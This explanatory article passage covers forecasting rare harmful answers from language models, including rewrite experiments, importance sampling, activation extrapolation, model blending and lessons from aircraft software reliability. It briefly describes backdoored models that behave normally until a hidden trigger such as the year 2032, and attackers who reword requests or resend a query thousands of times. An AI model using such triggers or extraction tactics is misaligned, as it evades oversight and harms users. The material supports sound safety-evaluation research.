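This evidence does not cover the smallest estimates. The method estimated one elicitation probability at five in a trillion, but the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary answers per request and excluded requests where none of those answers was harmful. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 is consistent with a rate as high as three in 10,000.

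### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had the language model Grok 3 rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target models. Small changes in wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to promote prejudice, the model Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling supported this pattern. In a test on 100 requests, with 100 tries per prompt, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites.

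The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to a test set and used them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability no higher than some limit, the chance that n new queries include one above it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if two in 1,000 test queries exceed the limit, F is 0.998 and there is a 63% chance that at least one of 500 new queries will exceed it. The predictions agreed well with the results for the remaining rewrites.

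This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Each request had 25 rewrites, and a random 30% of them went into the test set, so almost every request in the second set also appeared in the test set in different words. The formula uses only the probabilities observed in the test, without extending a line beyond them, so if no test query exceeds the limit, F is one and the predicted risk is zero for any number of queries. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their more efficient measurements with the extreme-value forecast, which would address that problem but bring back the assumption about the line.

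The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but most outside testers do not. A language model classified which answers were harmful, so its errors affect the estimates. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering, so they leave out failures that develop over a long task.

### Low-probability estimation

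A related line of work began at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic behavior by AI. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define *low-probability estimation* as estimating how often a model's output will have some property when measuring this by random sampling would take too long. The developer must specify exactly how the inputs are generated and which outputs have the property.

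ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes deliberately simple experiments on language models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The experiments tested methods for estimating how often each model would produce a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have found no instances of the target.

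One approach was importance sampling over inputs. The researchers favored inputs that made the target output more likely, then reweighted the results. The other, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach values that produce the target output. It does not require finding any input that produces that output.

In one version, the researchers record the model's final internal state for many inputs and split each state into two parts. If the two parts vary independently, the researchers can pair any first part with any second part, so 1,000 recorded states yield a million artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the target output. It can be above zero even if none of the 1,000 real inputs produced that output, but it may be badly wrong if the parts are not independent.

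Importance sampling gave the better estimates. A reply in the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls this a negative result for ARC's own ideas, because the method inspired by them did worse than the baseline. The reply adds that these first experiments are not conclusive.

ARC still sees a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, which is that we can sometimes estimate an output's probability even when we can't find an input that produces it. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that string by treating the output as random. A dangerous model might be similar if the conditions that trigger its bad behavior were too hard to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives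 the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Since then, researchers including Angell and colleagues have tested importance sampling on full answers, and others have tried different shortcuts. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the blend moves in equal steps toward the original model, they predict 0.01% at the next step.

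Pernice and Aranguri tried this method on requests that the small model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. It matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, and needed up to 30 times fewer responses from the model. They warn that the straight-line trend is only an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere. Beating random sampling has been ARC's central goal since 2025, according to *Competing with sampling*, a summary of its research plans.

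### The older argument about critical software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft computers decades earlier. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended this figure as reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show that a system met the requirement.

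In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a demonstration would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but one failure would still give a poor estimate of the rate.

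They also examined a method similar to the forecasts for language models. Software usually becomes more reliable as programmers fix the faults that testing reveals, so engineers plot the failure rate after each fix and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and found that programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Even if the line were exact, finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

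Faster testing helps only if a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that enough tests for a system that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years, at a tenth of a second per test. But users of a popular chatbot send queries faster than a developer could reasonably test them.

### What n clean tests say about the next n

Suppose a model passes n independent tests and its unknown failure rate is p. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. If every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the average chance of n clean tests is

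∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the average chance that 2n tests are all clean is 1/(2n + 1). The probability that the next n are clean, given that the first n were, is the second figure divided by the first:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

For any large n, the chance that n clean tests will be followed by n more is about one half. It is 50.02% after 1,000 clean tests and even closer to 50% after a million. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for running time. With no other information, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again.

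After n clean tests, the formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m uses will all be clean. With 1,000 clean tests, the probability of a million clean uses is about 0.1%. To be 99% sure of a million clean uses, the developer would need about 99 million clean tests.

These results depend on the uniform prior, which is rather pessimistic because it treats a failure rate of 90% as just as plausible as one near zero. The table shows the results for different priors after the same 1,000 clean tests.

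| Belief before the tests | Chance that the next 1,000 uses are clean | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favors extreme rates | 71% | 3.2% |
| 50% chance that the model never fails; otherwise, every rate is equally likely | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| 50% chance that the model never fails; otherwise, it fails once in a million uses | 99.95% | 68% |

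In the third row, the tests are very informative, because a model with a typical failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. In the fourth, they add almost no information, because a model that fails once in a million uses would nearly always pass 1,000 tests. The 68% therefore comes almost entirely from the developer's initial belief about whether the model ever fails, and someone has to justify that belief with evidence other than the tests.

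### What other evidence would have to show

Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence that might justify strong confidence before testing, including the developer's record. If ten earlier products all met the standard, the same formula with m = 1 gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. That is far below the confidence an aircraft needs, and it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that the old ones actually met the standard.

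A second kind is redundancy. If two independent safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. The developer would therefore have to show how often both safeguards fail together, which is also rare and hard to measure.

A mathematical proof can in principle rule out a failure, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. To prove that a language model never gives a harmful answer, the developer would first need to define a harmful answer precisely. The claim would also be hard to defend, because a model that picks words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any text.

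Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that the total would still often fall several orders of magnitude short. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

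In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held their basic conclusion but denied that it set a fixed limit for every system. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the checks on the output could be trusted. The same doubt applies to language models that judge other models' answers.

The new forecasts have an advantage over the tests these engineers studied. An engineer can learn how strong a bridge is by overloading it, because damage increases with stress. Littlewood and Strigini explain that ordinary software has no comparable measure, since it fails on particular combinations of events and may give no warning. For language models, elicitation probabilities provide something like that measure. A model that complies once in 1,000 attempts is closer to regular failure than one that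 complies once in a billion, even if both pass the test. This is a good reason to expect more from forecasting here than in 1993, but only for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to another. A model that misbehaves only after a hidden trigger might show no such rise.

### When the assumptions fail

Each method adds something to the data that the test itself cannot confirm.

| Method | Added assumption |
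|---|---|
| Counting clean tests | The prior belief about the failure rate is reasonable |
| Extreme-value forecast | The line through the ten highest scores continues far beyond the test |
| Importance sampling with an unsafe copy | The copy often produces the kinds of harmful answers that the original would |
| Activation extrapolation | The chosen model of the internal numbers, such as two independent parts, holds for rare values too |
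| Blending with a less safe model | The trend across the blends continues to the original |

All of them also assume that the test queries resemble those people will send, and a change in users can break this assumption even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new group of users sends one query in 100,000, and each of its queries has a 10% chance of a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries drawn from all users would have a 1% chance of including one from this group. At a million queries a day, the group would receive about one harmful answer a day. If the developer ran the test before the group arrived, it could not detect the risk by analyzing the scores.

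A new model requires new measurements, because the scores, the unsafe copy and the trend across blends are all specific to one model. Results for the old model can still inform the prior belief about the new one, but even a small safety fix can introduce a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

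Deliberate misuse is harder to forecast because attackers do not send random queries. Someone who finds a query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 can send it 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attacker can also reword a request repeatedly and use the version that works best, and the experiments with rewrites show how much this can help. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers. A developer could include an automated attacker in the test, but the forecast might not hold for attackers with better methods.

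Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, using users' actual queries. The developer could see the maximum probability rising before the first harmful answer, whereas reviewing finished conversations can only find harm that has already occurred. The measurements would also show when users began asking for different things. The warning might still come too late if a single new query were enough to cause a catastrophe.
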